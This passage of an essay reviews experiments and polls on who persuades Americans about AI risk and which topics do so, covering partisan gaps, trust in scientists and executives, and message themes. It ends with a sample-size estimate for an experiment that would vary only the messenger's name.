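The closest thing to a proper test is an online experiment by three economists, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025). *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* analysed answers from 2,142 Americans. Some read a short text about how AI could cut energy use in buildings, and others read that AI might soon use as much electricity as a country like Sweden. Each text had two versions, one crediting its figures to scientists and the other to a news article. A fifth group read nothing.

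The text's content strongly affected people's opinions, but its source made little difference. On a scale from −100 to +100, the warning lowered people's opinion of AI's effect on the environment by about 29 points, and the positive text raised it by about 21. The warning lowered opinion by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from the news. It increased support for stricter environmental rules by 8 points when it came from a scientist and by 3 when it came from the news, but that gap could easily be chance.

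Brodeur and colleagues found a significant difference between the two sources on only one question, whether people would prefer a fridge with AI in it. They made 28 comparisons (14 questions for each of two kinds of message), so one or two significant differences would be expected by chance.

The experiment could have missed a small effect. Its designers wanted an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which takes 394 people per group, and they had about 430. But the average climate message in the review by Rode and colleagues shifted attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations. An 80% chance of detecting a difference that small between two sources would take about 2,450 people per group.

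The result is also weak evidence about unexpected messengers such as admirals or pastors, because readers expect scientists and journalists to report that data centres use a lot of power. The two versions differed by only a few words, and readers of the news version could guess that a scientist had worked out the figures. The result still suggests that swapping one ordinary source for another is not worth much effort.

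Nobody appears to have published a randomised test in which a religious leader, a military officer or a Republican warns about AI. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, who had earlier tested military and Republican leaders as messengers on climate change, surveyed attitudes to AI in *Trust, experience, and innovation* (2025). They found that people's concerns about AI were related to their general trust in science and to whether they had used a chatbot, but the survey did not vary the messenger.

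### Warnings from the usual people

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of ordinary warnings about AI, which gives a baseline for judging what an unexpected messenger adds. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found that it made little difference. But the researchers also gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about AI catastrophe, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. These readers' views changed substantially in a single sitting.

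Hou and colleagues paid participants $16.50 and excluded anyone who did badly on a comprehension test, so the readers were unusually attentive. The researchers did not survey them again later. Even so, the articles changed readers' views without an unexpected messenger.

A talk at Harvard in March 2026 gives a similar impression. Nate Soares, one of the least surprising people to warn about AI, discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares 89 audience members' answers from before and after the talk. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised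 theirs, and 20% lowered it.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and 93% already thought preventing it should be a global priority. Some may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. It is unclear whether a Republican admiral would have persuaded them more or less than Soares did. But a campaign that looks for admirals because it assumes safety researchers can't persuade anyone is probably mistaken, at least about newcomers willing to listen for an hour.

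*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) came close to testing how AI experts respond to different messengers. It randomly gave each expert a passage by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a passage from a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. But each author made his own argument, so if Russell's readers had become more worried than Aschenbrenner's, the cause could have been either Russell's reputation or what he wrote.

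### Whom people say they trust

Polls about trust are far more common than experiments, and they mostly agree. The Future of Life Institute released a poll of 2,000 adults with its October 2025 statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that respondents trusted university researchers most for guidance on AI safety, followed by international bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody, as did 29% of conservatives and 31% of Republican women. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) also reports that people trust independent scientists most and do not trust chief executives.

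Americans view AI scientists less favorably than other scientists. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* describes surveys from 2024 and 2025 in which Americans rated AI scientists below climate scientists, mainly because they felt AI science was causing unintended consequences. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025), the paper behind this finding, Dror Walter and colleagues add that people's politics predicted their view of climate science much better than their view of AI.

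Trusting a type of person is different from being persuaded by one, so trust ratings alone don't show that campaigners should recruit professors and avoid anyone who builds AI. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, participants rated their trust in information from different sources before they read anything. In the group that read no text, scientists scored 74 out of 100 and the news media scored 47. Yet among participants randomly assigned to read a warning, one from the news was as persuasive as one from a scientist.

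People can also share a speaker's fear while distrusting the speaker. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. At least 47% therefore gave both answers. Some of them probably distrust the executives because they think AI is dangerous. The low rating for AI scientists may have a similar cause, since someone who thinks the field is careless already partly agrees with a researcher who calls it dangerous.

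Answers about trust also depend heavily on the question. Fathom (2025) reports that 50% of Americans trusted technology companies to govern AI effectively, whereas only 24% of Quinnipiac's respondents had some or a lot of trust in AI companies' leaders. Opinion may have changed between the two polls, and people may also think better of a company whose products they use than of the person who runs it.

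### Jobs, children and extinction

The subject of a warning may matter more than the speaker. In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation and its partners tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and the least compelling.

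Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, and ranked last or second-to-last with most groups. The theme mattered more than the tactic. For jobs and children, plainly stating the risk worked better than telling people that many others agreed, which is the tactic closest to using a messenger.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". Their method can't show that, because it measures only which messages people prefer. A message that came last might still have changed many minds, and the articles that Hou and colleagues used did change people's views. Trippenbach and colleagues also ran their test before the break-in at Hugging Face, which seems to have made a catastrophe easier to imagine.

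No speaker appeared in these messages, so the test can't directly compare the importance of subject and speaker. Given this test and the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, a reasonable guess is that the choice of subject matters more than the choice between two respectable sources. But changing the subject also changes what people learn. Someone who hears that AI will take his job may come to support regulation without worrying that people could lose control of AI.

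Some messengers can also suit particular messages. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to the oldest participants and to people who had voted for Trump. These groups would probably also listen to a retired general, and the climate experiments suggested that generals are most effective when they talk about security. Nobody has tested a retired general delivering a message about AI and weapons of mass destruction.

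### Concern in both parties

Climate campaigners looked for Republican messengers because Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to believe in climate change. There has been no such gap on AI. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that members of both parties were equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults that October and found almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats in how risky they thought AI was for society.

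More recent polls have asked about regulation and the speed of AI development, and some show larger differences. The table includes polls described in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), Fox News (2026), and Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

| Date and source | Opinion | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
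|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | – | 50% |
| October 2025, Eom and colleagues | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 48.7% | 49.5% | 47.0% |
| February–March 2026, Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 72% | 53% |
| May 2026, Fox News | Protecting the public matters more than innovation | 83% | 82% | 77% |
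| September 2026, Ortutay and Sanders | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | – | About 50% |

Most Republicans already worry about AI. In the September poll, most people in both parties also thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. A messenger, even a Republican one, therefore can't do much to raise these concerns.

The gap between the parties on AI may be widening. In late May, an Economist/YouGov poll found a gap of only five points on whether AI was advancing too quickly. In the late September poll, the gap was about 25 points. The two pollsters worded the question differently, so the real change may be much smaller. But Trump had called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax ten days before the September poll began, and some of his supporters may have adopted his view.

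There were earlier signs of a split too. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that 44% of Republicans had become more positive about AI over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people's beliefs about AI's economic effects tended to follow party lines. If Republicans as a group become sceptical about the danger, Republican messengers will have more people to persuade and will find it riskier to speak.

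### Who is still sceptical

In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 25% of Americans were not concerned that AI might threaten human survival. The Bryson Gillette poll gives more detail about such people. It classed 16% of adults as "bought in", meaning they wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business or as fast as possible. Two-thirds of this group were men, 39% were under 35, 22% worked in technology and 47% were Republicans. They tended to trust AI companies, university researchers and technology journalists.

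An admiral or a pastor seems a poor choice for this audience. This audience might listen to Altman or Amodei, although conservatives in the focus groups found them unconvincing. A warning from an executive they admire would also surprise them more than it would surprise people who already dislike the industry.

Age does not reliably predict concern about AI. Eom and colleagues found that 57% of people aged 18 to 25 thought AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44% of those over 64. But Fox News found that 69% of voters under 30 thought regulation urgent, compared with 84% of those over 64. Young people seem to include many of the Americans most worried about AI and many of those most enthusiastic about it.

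Some people agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about the remedy. In the Fox News poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on regulating AI, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. A Republican known for being tough on China might make a difference in this disagreement, as hawks sometimes did on arms control. In the focus groups, some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unrestrained, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

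People can also worry about AI without giving it much thought. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in five countries in which the public ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. An unexpected messenger might make AI seem more urgent without changing how dangerous people think it is, and a poll that measures only perceived danger would miss that effect.

Polls of the public also don't measure the views of politicians, who may be more sceptical than their voters. A senator's vote is better evidence of their views than any of these surveys.

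### What an adequate test would need

A good experiment would show participants the same warning and change only the name attached to it. The October 2025 statement suits this design because the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the admiral Mike Mullen, the evangelical leader Walter Kim and the computer scientist Stuart Russell all signed the same thirty words. An experimenter could truthfully attribute the text to any of them. One control group could read the statement with no name, and another could read about something else.

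The experimenter would also have to measure surprise. Before reading the statement, a randomly chosen half of the participants could say what they expected the speaker to think about superintelligence. If surprise makes a statement more persuasive, the people whose expectations were most wrong should change their minds most, even among those who share the speaker's party. Comparing the two halves would show whether the question itself had made people pay more attention to the speaker's name.

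Afterwards, the experimenter should ask participants separately how credible they find the speaker, how dangerous they think AI is, and whether they support a ban. The experimenter should ask again a few weeks later to see whether any effect lasts.

Such a test needs a lot of people. Suppose 50% of those who read the statement under Russell's name think superintelligence is dangerous, and 55% of those who read it under Mullen's name do. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

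*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two proportions. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Here the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 people per group.

Testing whether Mullen's advantage is five points larger among Republicans than among Democrats requires about four times as many people as before, because it compares two differences that each have their own random error. There are now four groups instead of two (two speakers for each of two parties), and each group must be about twice as large.

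| What the experiment should detect | People per group | Groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% against 55% | 1,560 | 2 | 3,120 |
| 50% against 52% | 9,800 | 2 | 19,600 |
| A five-point difference between the parties in the speaker's effect | 3,120 | 4 | 12,480 |

The second row may be the most realistic, because the better climate messages shifted attitudes by only one to four points. If a third of the participants skipped the follow-up survey, an experimenter would need to start with about 4,700 people instead of 3,120 to detect a five-point difference weeks later.

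These experiments are not very expensive. Brodeur and colleagues paid each participant 75 cents. At that rate, even the experiment with 19,600 people would cost about $15,000 in participant payments, plus the survey platform's fees and the cost of finding enough Republicans. By comparison, the Future of Life Institute budgeted up to $8 million for its 2026 advertising campaign.
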